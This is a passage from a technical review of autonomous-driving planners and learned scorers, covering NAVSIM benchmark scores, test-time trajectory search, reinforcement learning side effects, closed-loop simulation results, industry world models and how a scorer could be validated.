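| nuScenes | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| PandaSet | 35.1 | 38.0 |
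| Waymo | 44.2 | 42.8 |

Over all 345 scenarios, the HUGSIM score rose from 35.7 to 38.3. On the Waymo streets, the collision subscore improved from 64.0 to 70.3, but route completion fell from 56.5 to 51.1 per cent, which lowered the total score there. Xu and colleagues take the HUGSIM results as a sign of genuinely safer driving. These results are better evidence of that than the NAVSIM gains, because nobody tuned the search for HUGSIM and the planner had to deal with the consequences of its own actions. But HUGSIM's score uses much the same terms as PDMS, so it would miss many of the same faults.

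### Longer search and unsuitable scorers

With iPad as the planner, EPDMS peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the imperfect match between the scorer and EPDMS. For example, the scorer does not predict extended comfort, which compares successive plans.

Goodhart's law would predict this rise and fall, but the evidence comes from a very small set of 16 original scenes and 204 follow-ups. Xu and colleagues also used this set to choose their settings, and it overlaps with navhard. Results on it can differ from those on all of navhard. When Rao and colleagues reproduced TOAD, it lowered DrivoR's EPDMS on the small set from 61.6 to 56.5 but raised the navhard average.

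Zhu and colleagues repeated the longer search on navhard with a DrivoR scorer that predicts PDMS, and also measured driving direction. After one round, the candidate with the highest predicted score had gained 0.8 points of PDMS, but its direction subscore had fallen from 94 to 91 and its EPDMS from 80.9 to 79.5. Later rounds changed little. TOAD returns the centre of its distribution instead of this top candidate. After ten rounds, the centre trajectory had a direction subscore of 93.1, compared with 90.6 for the top candidate, probably because averaging several good samples reduces the effect of chance on the result.

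Zhu and colleagues then ran TOAD with its scorer for the second version of NAVSIM, which includes driving direction, and direction compliance no longer fell. The two scorers also differ in other ways, but this result would be expected if compliance had fallen before because the earlier scorer left out direction.

The choice of scorer matters far more than the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues ran the same search with three scorers and measured EPDMS on navhard.

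| Planner | No search | DrivoR's scorer | SparseDriveV2's scorer | GTRS-A's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 49.7 | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | 56.3 | 40.1 | 24.7 |

SparseDriveV2 and GTRS-A are strong planners when they score their own vocabularies. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two planners' scorers fail here because they learned only from a fixed set of trajectories and never received labels for anything in between. DrivoR's scorer instead learned from new trajectories that a network generated for each scene. When GTRS-A's scorer chose among DrivoR's proposals, EPDMS fell to 38.2 before any search, and the search lowered it further to 24.7.

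Xu and colleagues prevented most of this damage with two safeguards. The search stopped once the scorer's confidence in the best samples dropped by a fifth, and the new trajectory replaced the old one only if the planner's own scorer also gave it a higher score. DrivoR then scored 54.2 with GTRS-A's scorer and 54.8 with SparseDriveV2's, about the same as without a search.

The anchoring penalty is a further safeguard that even DrivoR's scorer needs. Removing it lowered EPDMS on the small set by 4.5 points for DrivoR and 4.1 for iPad. Someone can also cause errors deliberately. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) shows that tampered camera images lead learned scorers to pick unsafe trajectories.

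A planner can also optimise a learned scorer without searching. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of GTRS, one trained on expert driving and one trained to predict the driving score. The second had a higher PDMS (90.3 against 89.3), but its gain in EPDMS was too small to distinguish from zero, and its lane-keeping score was lower (86.6 against 87.5). The simulated car followed the second version's plans slightly more closely. These gains and losses are much smaller than the collapse when TOAD used GTRS-A's scorer outside its vocabulary.

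### Better candidates, worse choices

A search can fail because no better trajectory exists nearby or because the scorer picks the wrong one. Rao and colleagues measured these two causes separately. They took the 64 best proposals from each of six planners and added 960 new trajectories per scene. Three fifths of the new trajectories came from searching for a high score under DrivoR's scorer, and the rest were random variations. They then computed the actual PDMS of every trajectory. The table compares each result with the original 64 proposals. In its last two columns, the baseline is the PDMS of the proposal that DrivoR's scorer chose from those 64.

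| Planner | Change in best available PDMS | Change when DrivoR's scorer chooses alone | Change when two scorers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | +1.47 | −1.49 | +0.28 |
| GTRS | +0.50 | −1.50 | −0.05 |
| Hydra-MDP | +0.49 | −1.75 | +0.10 |
| iPad | +0.36 | −1.88 | +0.46 |
| RAP-DINO | +0.45 | −1.49 | +0.76 |
| DrivoR | +0.22 | −1.89 | +0.29 |

For all six planners, the larger pool contained better trajectories, yet DrivoR's scorer chose worse ones on average. This is strong evidence of overoptimisation, since the pool grew while the scorer and scenes stayed the same. WoTE, by contrast, could increase its candidates from 256 to 1,024 without harm. Its additional candidates came from clusters of human driving, while many of those added in this experiment already had inflated scores.

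The second scorer came from the planner ChainFlow-VLA. A new trajectory could replace the original only if DrivoR's scorer rated it higher and ChainFlow-VLA's did not rate it lower. If several qualified, the replacement was the one with the largest minimum gain across the two scorers. This rule undid the harm from the larger pool but brought little further benefit. With two scorers used on both the original and enlarged pools, adding the 960 trajectories changed PDMS by −0.17 to +0.36 points.

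A second scorer can help choose a replacement for the planner's original trajectory and decide whether to use it. Rao and colleagues tested each use separately. When the planner had to accept a replacement, ranking by both scorers gained 1.45 to 2.35 points over ranking by one. When DrivoR's scorer had already picked the replacement, a veto by the second scorer gained 1.21 to 2.03 points. The two gains overlap. In the complete DriveTTO system, which keeps the veto, ranking by DrivoR's scorer alone instead of by both made almost no difference to PDMS. Because these experiments measure results by PDMS, they do not show whether two scorers would catch a fault in the PDMS formula.

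DriveTTO combines planner proposals, small changes to the controls and blends of the two, and checks many of these steps with both scorers. Some scenes leave very little room for error. In one, moving the requested end point by 5 centimetres changed PDMS from 100 to 0. The search starts from ChainFlow-VLA, which scores zero in 198 of navtest's 12,146 scenes. The next table shows what the search repaired and what it broke across navtest, averaged over three runs.

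| Method | PDMS | Zero scores repaired | New zero scores | Scenes that lost over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 94.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy search of similar speed | 95.10 | 17 | 1 | 11 |
| DriveTTO | 95.51 | 102 | 41 | 118 |
| DriveTTO with an extra early check | 95.39 | 52 | 16 | 52 |
| DriveTTO with a check of the final result | 95.06 | 11 | 3 | 21 |

The extra checks keep the planner's original trajectory unless both scorers rate the new one higher. They prevent many of the new failures but also block many repairs. DriveTTO has the best average, but it collides or leaves the road in 41 scenes where the original planner did neither. A developer who must not make any situation worse might reasonably prefer the simpler search, which repairs fewer failures but adds about one new failure. DriveTTO also takes a median of 1.31 seconds per decision, which is slow for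 a car.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues also studied planners that optimised the rule-based score itself. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD are built on vision-language models. Each has two published versions, one trained by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive used PDMS with slightly different weights and added a reward for staying close to the human trajectory.

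In the table below, the direction and lane-keeping columns are NAVSIM subscores. Jitter is the total unevenness in a plan's heading changes. The last column gives the largest distance between the plan and the path the simulated car drove. EPDMS is the single-stage version on navtest.

| Planner | Training | PDMS | EPDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (rad) | Plan to path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
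| ReCogDrive-2B | Imitation | 86.3 | 83.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| | Reinforcement | 90.5 | 85.4 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 1.69 | 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Imitation | 86.9 | 84.2 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | Reinforcement | 90.3 | 85.9 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | Imitation | 87.9 | 85.4 | 98.7 | 86.3 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| | Reinforcement | 90.5 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 85.1 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| NoRD | Imitation | 73.8 | 71.5 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
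| | Reinforcement | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.3 | 82.7 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

PDMS rose for every planner. In ReCogDrive, everything in the last four columns got worse. Qwen-Drive changed less, and the simulated car followed its plans more closely than before. NoRD improved in almost every respect, perhaps because its imitation version was so much weaker. Optimising PDMS therefore doesn't necessarily worsen the aspects of driving it leaves out.

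### Three blind spots in the score

To compute a trajectory's PDMS, the benchmark drives it with a simulated controller, measures the resulting motion, turns each measurement into a subscore and combines the subscores. Zhu and colleagues looked for steps where a difference in driving can be lost.

PDMS gives driving direction no weight, so 8.8 metres of wrong-way driving hardly changed the score in the 42 matched pairs. Zhu and colleagues rescored these pairs with direction included. The wrong-way trajectories scored 0.278 lower when direction had a weight of 5 in the average, like progress, and 0.797 lower when it was a multiplier, as in EPDMS. The ReCogDrive rows show that direction compliance can fall in practice when a planner trains on PDMS.

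Comfort is scored pass or fail, so changes within its limits don't affect the score. Zhu and colleagues examined Plan-R1, a planner tested in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. After reinforcement learning, its driving score rose from 85.5 to 88.9. Its average peak jerk along the road also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed, but the share of comfortable drives hardly changed. Passengers might not notice the increase in jerk, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13.

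Replacing the pass mark for comfort with a graded subscore would not necessarily change which planner scores higher. DiffusionDrive v2, which adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, outscores the original on two sets of difficult scenes. It kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its lead under three graded versions of the comfort subscore.

NAVSIM scores the path that the simulated car drives, which can be much smoother than the plan because the controller smooths the motion. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

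To test how much the score depends on the plan's shape, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the waypoints of DiffusionDrive v2. This removed 70 to 74 per cent of the jitter and changed average PDMS by less than one point. They also evened out the speed in Qwen-Drive's plans, which cut the largest rate of change in speed from 2.46 to 1.31 metres per second squared and lowered PDMS by 0.02 points. Training a planner on PDMS therefore barely rewards smooth plans. That isn't dangerous in itself, because real cars also have controllers that smooth their motion, but it makes the planner depend on the controller.

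The official two-stage test on navhard gave early evidence that PDMS gains from reinforcement learning may not carry over to EPDMS. On the test's 450 original scenes, reinforcement learning had raised PDMS by 10.5 points for ReCogDrive-2B, 7.9 for ReCogDrive-8B and 6.3 for Qwen-Drive. In the two-stage test, their EPDMS changed by −0.8, −0.8 and +0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Extended comfort, which measures how often successive plans agree, fell sharply, in ReCogDrive-2B's case from 76 to 33 in the first stage. NoRD still gained 7.9 points in the two-stage test.

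### One planner, two ways to carry out its plans

Zhu and colleagues then let the planners drive in closed loop on 288 scenes from the test set of World Engine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each drive lasted four seconds, the planner made a new plan every half second, and other road users repeated their recorded motion. The researchers compared two ways of carrying out the plans. In one, a tracking controller steered a simplified car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car at the exact position and speed planned for half a second later.

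The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation. The first four planners were optimised with reinforcement learning, while the last row adds TOAD's search to DrivoR. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Planner | Controller: before | after | change | Playback: before | after | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 | 79.8 | +21.8 | 68.8 | 45.2 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 | 78.6 | +15.8 | 69.0 | 49.0 | −20.0 |
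| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 | 83.4 | +13.6 | 78.7 | 39.8 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 | 64.8 | +18.6 | 51.6 | 67.2 | +15.6 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 84.3 | 91.6 | +7.3 | 76.1 | 85.4 | +9.3 |

After reinforcement learning, every planner improved with the controller, but both ReCogDrive versions and Qwen-Drive became much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 of the 288 scenes with playback, up from 26, while with the controller that number fell from 66 to 27. For each version of a planner, the first plan in a scene was identical under both methods, so the difference came from how the simulator carried out the plans and from the new plans that followed.

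Qwen-Drive's speed shows how this can happen. Suppose a plan calls for 8 metres per second after half a second and 7 after a full second, so the car should be slowing down. Half a second later the car is doing 8, and the new plan calls for 9.5 at the moment for which the old plan had called for 7. The car has sped up by 1.5 metres per second although the old plan was to brake. Zhu and colleagues split each change in speed into these two parts:

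$$\underbrace{9.5-8}_{\text{actual change}}=\underbrace{(7-8)}_{\text{planned change}}+\underbrace{(9.5-7)}_{\text{revision}}.$$

After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive's average revision rose from −0.27 to +2.17 metres per second with playback and from −0.06 to +0.58 with the controller. In an earlier set of playback drives, 83 per cent of the plans included a slowdown, but in 196 of 287 scenes every new plan set a higher speed than the previous one. In one of these scenes, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second within four seconds and left the road at a junction. In the same scene, the imitation version stopped, then drove on slowly and stayed on the road.

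Replanning seems essential to the reversal. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole drive, switching from the controller to playback changed its score after reinforcement learning by only half a point.

### What the reversal leaves open

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans, so that their effects appear only with playback. They have not identified which part of the motion matters, and they do not claim that training favoured such plans because the controller would hide their faults.

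The study also doesn't show why NoRD and TOAD kept their gains. NoRD chooses from a fixed vocabulary of human trajectories, and TOAD penalises discomfort and distance from the original plan. Either restriction could keep a planner from depending on one particular controller, but a proper test would need versions of both without the restrictions. The study compares only one published model of each kind, so it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same reversal.

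No real car follows its plan exactly, so playback is not the more realistic of the two methods. But a real car's controller also differs from NAVSIM's, and its tyres and brakes respond differently, so we can't conclude from the reversal that these planners would crash on the road. It does show that a gain of more than 20 points can depend on a part of the simulator that most results tables leave out. The tests covered only four-second drives, in scenes where another planner had failed, with traffic that did not react.

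### Changing the reward before training on it

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a reward because they expected their planner to exploit it. They worked with Waymo's rater feedback score, which relies on human judgement instead of traffic rules. For each scene, people have rated up to three trajectories. A planned trajectory receives the rating of a nearby rated trajectory, reduced according to the distance between them after three and five seconds. If several rated trajectories are nearby, the highest resulting score counts.

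Lu and colleagues saw two ways to exploit this score. The plan could wander between the two checked moments without losing points. It could also learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest to copy in each training scene. Their training reward therefore checks the plan after every second from one to five, and replaces the best result with a weighted sum over all rated trajectories. For moment *a*, with ratings $y_p$ and closeness $d_{p,a}$, the reward is

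$$\tilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{0.3\,y_p}}{\sum_q e^{0.3\,y_q}}\;y_p\,d_{p,a}.$$

Suppose the raters scored waiting behind the van 9 and overtaking it 6. The weights are then 0.71 and 0.29. If closeness is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the other trajectory, a plan that matches waiting scores 6.4 and one that matches overtaking scores 1.7, compared with 9 and 6 under the original score. Since the weights depend only on the ratings, the planner can't change them by moving closer to one trajectory.

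Lu and colleagues trained the planner on 338 recorded sequences and tested it on 100 others with the original score. Its score started at 7.70. The table gives the highest score each version reached during training.

| Training reward | Highest score on the test sequences |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.99 |
| Checked every second | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum, factor 1.0 in the exponent | 8.15 |
| Both changes, factor 1.0 | 8.13 |
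| Both changes, factor 0.3 | 8.21 |
| Both changes, equal weights | 7.83 |

The weighted sum appears to help, but the evidence is modest. Lu and colleagues used the same 100 sequences to choose both the factor and the best point in training, so the highest scores are probably somewhat inflated. Checking the plan every second brought no improvement, and could hardly have done so, because the original score doesn't cover what happens between the third and fifth seconds. Testing whether the change keeps the plan from wandering would require a separate measurement of the path, such as those Zhu and colleagues used.

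The choice of training trajectories also mattered. Lu and colleagues had the planner try two trajectories for each of eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as turning, changing lane or braking. When it instead tried 16 versions of the one manoeuvre it rated most likely, the test score peaked at 7.86 and then fell while the training score kept rising. They describe this as typical of reward hacking, but a planner that had memorised its 338 training sequences would produce the same pattern.

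## Evidence from closed-loop simulation and real vehicles

A planner with a higher NAVSIM score may drive no better once other road users react to it and its small errors build up. Closed-loop simulators can test this cheaply. Road tests are better evidence, but companies publish few details about them, usually covering the whole driving system rather than the scorer alone.

### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

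*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a paper by researchers at Bosch, collects published results for 15 planners. Eight of them have both a PDMS from NAVSIM and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator.

| Planner | NC | EP | PDMS | Driving Score | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
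| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

The Bosch team compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

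where $d_i$ is the difference between planner *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of planners. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Here the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 0.90. For displacement error, the older open-loop measure, the team found a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners. The sign is the expected one, since a lower error is better, but the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance.

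PDMS therefore separates weak designs from strong ones fairly well, but it is less useful for ranking planners with similar scores. Hydra-NeXt leads WoTE by 0.3 points of PDMS but by 12 points of Driving Score. SafeDrive leads VADv2 by 2.3 points of PDMS but trails it by 9 points of Driving Score. With eight planners, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. Driving Scores also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner.

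Among the subscores, progress (EP) predicts the Driving Score best, with a correlation of 0.83, followed by drivable area compliance (DAC) at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and no at-fault collision (NC) at 0.45. The product of NC, DAC and EP has a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full PDMS, and so does DAC times EP, which contains no collision term. The PDMS's high correlation is therefore little evidence that NAVSIM's collision subscore predicts collisions in closed loop. These results aren't evidence against the subscore either, because the eight planners barely differ in NC. Leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise NC's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

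The Bosch team attributes SafeDrive's poor closed-loop result to excessive caution, which CARLA penalises, but the team's own data give this explanation little support. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both beat it on Bench2Drive. The Driving Scores in the table also follow a protocol that reports slow driving separately, so slow-driving penalties should not have lowered them.

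Another problem is that each pair of scores comes from two separately trained networks, one trained on real recordings for NAVSIM and the other on CARLA demonstrations for Bench2Drive. In WoTE's case even the design differs, since its closed-loop version extends another planner. The correlation therefore shows that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, but not whether a change that raises one planner's PDMS will also improve its driving, which is what a developer usually wants to know. The Bosch team cites research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one design received more data and computing power, but this relationship did not hold across designs. *BridgeSim*, which presents a platform that runs planners in both kinds of test, reports, however, that gains on PDMS-type metrics do not reliably transfer to closed loop.

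### Training on reconstructed failures

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it changes the training of a single planner and measures that planner both ways. Its system turns the planner's failures into training scenes.

1. A base planner, trained by imitation, plans a trajectory for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator executes it. Scenes in which the car collides or leaves the road count as failures. In half of NAVSIM's training set, the team found 5,340 of them.
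2. Software reconstructs each failure scene in three dimensions from camera images and LiDAR. It stores vehicles separately from the background, so it can move them and render what the cameras would see from a new position.
3. A behaviour world model generates trajectories for the surrounding traffic, given the ego vehicle's planned action. The team can steer it towards dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in.
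4. The planner drives through these scenes, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.

The training objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big].$$

The reward *r* depends on the situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and γ discounts later rewards. Given the camera images $o_t$, the KL term measures how far the planner $\pi_\phi$ has moved from the base planner $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and λ weights this penalty. The reward is a fixed formula for collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. World Engine combines a learned world model with this hand-written reward function, and the car drives without the world model.

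The test in *World Engine* uses 288 scenes from NAVSIM's test set in which a planner of this kind tends to fail. A four-second drive succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road.

| Training after imitation | Open-loop PDMS | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop EP | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base planner) | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
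| Recordings of failure scenes | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of failure scenes | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated drives, no behaviour world model | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on recordings of failure scenes raised the open-loop score by 12 points but did not change the closed-loop success rate. The full system reached nearly the same open-loop score, yet its failures fell from about 76 scenes to 32. This is strong evidence that a PDMS gain does not always improve closed-loop performance, and that closed-loop training helps.

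A high success rate can also hide a lack of progress. The planner trained on synthetic replays succeeded in 87 per cent of scenes but made much less progress than the base planner. The test lasts four seconds, so a car can often pass by hesitating. Adding the behaviour world model to the simulated drives also raised the success rate and lowered progress, so some of its benefit may come from greater caution. The full system still made slightly more progress than the base planner.

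Choosing test scenes for their difficulty puts the base planner at a disadvantage, since any change might happen to fix some of its failures. This can't explain the whole gain, because training on ordinary recordings brought no such improvement. A more serious concern is that the planner was trained and tested in the same kind of reconstructed world, where Hu and colleagues found that vehicles react about twice as hard as real ones. Some manoeuvres may succeed only because the simulated drivers brake so sharply.

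A base planner that had learned from about 50,000 scenes and was then trained with World Engine outperformed imitation learning on twice as many scenes. The team also claims that World Engine matches the effect of 10 to 14 times as much recorded data, but this extrapolates far beyond the 103,000 scenes they measured. Repeating the process made their small planner unstable. The method also can't discover a kind of danger that no recording contains. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this limit by inserting new road users into reconstructed scenes.

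### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

Li, Chen and colleagues applied the same method to Huawei's ADS, a driver-assistance system in more than a million cars. They started with a planner trained on 80,000 hours of driving, then trained it further on a mix of a million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. They tested both versions in closed loop, with the planner running on the car's own computer and receiving simulated sensor data.

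| Simulated test cases | Type of failure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Collisions | −45.5% |
| | Near misses (time to collision) | −13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

All six measures improved, including those for common driving, which makes it less likely that the planner traded one kind of failure for another. The project's web page presents the 45.5 per cent as the reduction in the simulated collision rate, but the figure applies only to cut-ins. Readers also can't tell from the percentage how many collisions there were, because a fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5 per cent.

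An AITO M9 with the new version drove a 65-kilometre route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route of town streets once at night. Nobody had to take over in these 200 kilometres. The base version needed one safety-critical intervention, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge into its lane. The other driver had to abandon the lane change. The new version slowed down early in a similar situation, but that was a different event with a different driver.

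If both versions needed one intervention every 200 kilometres on average, the new version would still have a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37 per cent, of completing the test without one. Zero interventions in 200 kilometres shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3/200, or one every 67 kilometres. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 kilometres at the same confidence would take about 3,000 kilometres without an intervention. The road test shows that the planner can operate a real car in city traffic, which most research planners have not done, but the evidence that the new version is safer than the old one comes almost entirely from simulation.

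### A world model that teaches steering

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a steering policy for openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, using a world model and no reward.

The world model generates the next camera image from recent images and the car's position. It also receives a one-second clip from later in the same recording, which shows where the human driver ended up. A second output of the same network predicts a path to that point. During training, the policy steers through the generated video and learns at each step to copy the action that would follow the predicted path. This is still imitation, but the examples include how to recover from the policy's own mistakes, such as drifting towards the kerb. The car runs the policy without the world model.

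The team compared three versions. One learned from recordings alone, another practised in a simpler simulator that redraws recorded images from a shifted position, and the third practised in the world model. The team ran the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator.

| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
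| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The version with the lowest error on recordings failed most of the driving tests. The two versions that had practised, one with a world model and one with redrawn images, passed nearly all of them, and the world model had no advantage in these tests.

The policy learned to exploit visual defects in the redrawn images. These defects grew with distance from the recorded path, so they revealed how far the car had strayed and which way it should steer. Goff and colleagues added noise to limit the information the policy can extract from each image to about 700 bits. Their world model had a different error, in that the car in the generated video moved less than half a metre when they commanded a half-metre sideways shift.

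Both practised versions then went to openpilot users. The paper reports about two months of driving from 500 people. The version trained in the world model was engaged for 52.5 per cent of the distance over 40,026 trips, and the other for 48.1 per cent over 47,047 trips. Drivers evidently found both useful, but engagement does not measure safety, because drivers supervise the system and decide when to switch it on. The policy also controls only the steering, while conventional radar cruise control handles the speed.

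### What other companies disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates its performance and finds weaknesses. The Critic is the closest to a learned scorer, but Waymo does not describe it as choosing among candidate trajectories on the road. All three systems build on one foundation model. If that model is wrong about some kind of situation, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may portray it wrongly, and the Critic may miss the mistake.

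In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the environments in its Simulator (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera and LiDAR data. One example starts from a real event and continues in generated images as the car evades a wrong-way vehicle. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these simulated worlds to train its system on rare situations.

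Waymo's cars have covered 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That mileage is evidence about the complete system, including its sensors and safety checks, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributed or how accurate the Critic is.

*World Modeling for Physical AI*, a post by a co-author of *World Engine* writing as kashyap7x, also describes Wayve's GAIA-3 and NVIDIA's OmniDreams as simulators. Like Waymo's model, each generates the traffic first and then the camera images, and all three are intended for closed-loop training. OmniDreams generates 12 frames a second on one graphics processor, fast enough to simulate a single drive roughly in real time if the cameras record ten frames a second. At that speed, generating four seconds for each of 256 candidates would take about 14 minutes. The post adds that reinforcement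 learning in today's reconstructed scenes makes only small adjustments to a planner, which still learns mostly by imitation.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a similar simulator in October 2025. It generates video in response to the planner's actions, so Tesla can test new versions in closed loop. In KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Pony.ai's chief technology officer presents the company's world model as a training system and argues that developers should check it against reality and correct it.

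*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a planner had fewer collisions and completed more of 1,000 NAVSIM test scenes after training in a world model. But Xiaomi's team used the same kind of model to simulate both training and testing, so the planner may partly have learned that model's peculiarities.

In these accounts, the companies use world models mainly to train and test planners. None describes a car that predicts a future for each candidate trajectory and scores it while driving. The companies' cars therefore provide little evidence about planners such as WoTE, which depend on such a scorer for every decision.

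### What it would take to validate a scorer

Guan and colleagues list world-model validation and safety assurance while driving among the field's open problems. In the most direct check of a scorer, the car would store the predicted subscores of every trajectory it chooses, and engineers would later compare them with what happened, looking for collisions, near misses and other failures.

Replanning complicates this comparison. A car that replans ten times a second drives only the first tenth of a second of each four-second trajectory. If it starts to overtake the parked van, then detects an oncoming car and brakes, the drive ends safely even though the first plan would have caused a crash. Engineers therefore need to check whether the chosen trajectory would have hit anyone, given where the other road users actually went. This check works only for the first second or so, because after that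 other drivers would have responded to the car's different path.

Rejected trajectories are another problem because the car never drives them, so their outcomes remain unknown. If the scorer wrongly predicts that overtaking would cause a crash, the car waits and the log contains no sign of the error. Simulators and test tracks can supply some of the missing outcomes.

The predicted probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events occur. If the scorer gives each of a million chosen trajectories a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, about 100 should turn out to be on a collision course. If 300 are, the scorer understates the risk threefold. Engineers have to check this on the chosen trajectories, because a scorer that is well calibrated across all 256 candidates can still overrate those it scores highest. At ten decisions a second, a vehicle makes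 a million decisions in 28 hours, but consecutive decisions usually concern the same situation, so they provide far less evidence than a million separate cases.

Ordinary driving contains few real conflicts, so validation also needs staged and recorded ones. For each conflict, engineers would check whether the scorer gives a low score to a trajectory that leads to a collision. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent conflicts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Showing that a scorer misses fewer than 1 per cent of collisions would therefore take about 300 independent conflicts with no misses. Even if a scorer had no misses in the six pedestrian-dummy trials at Wisconsin, its true miss rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The test set should also include near misses that ended safely, to reveal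 false alarms.

Every update requires new checks, even if the scorer stays the same. A new candidate generator can produce trajectories that the old scorer overrates, and a new camera changes the scorer's input. A different controller can change how the car carries out its plans, which reversed the gains of several planners in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues. Engineers also need to replace some of the test conflicts over time. If they keep adjusting the scorer until it passes the same 300 conflicts, passing them all no longer shows how it would perform on others.

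### Overruling the scorer

Even a validated scorer will sometimes be wrong, so developers can add a separate check that rejects dangerous trajectories whatever their score. In the simplest version, the check applies fixed rules to the positions and speeds of detected road users. Suppose overtaking the van takes 4 seconds in the opposite lane at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car approaches at 14. The two vehicles close a distance of

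$$(10+14)\times 4=96\ \text{metres}$$

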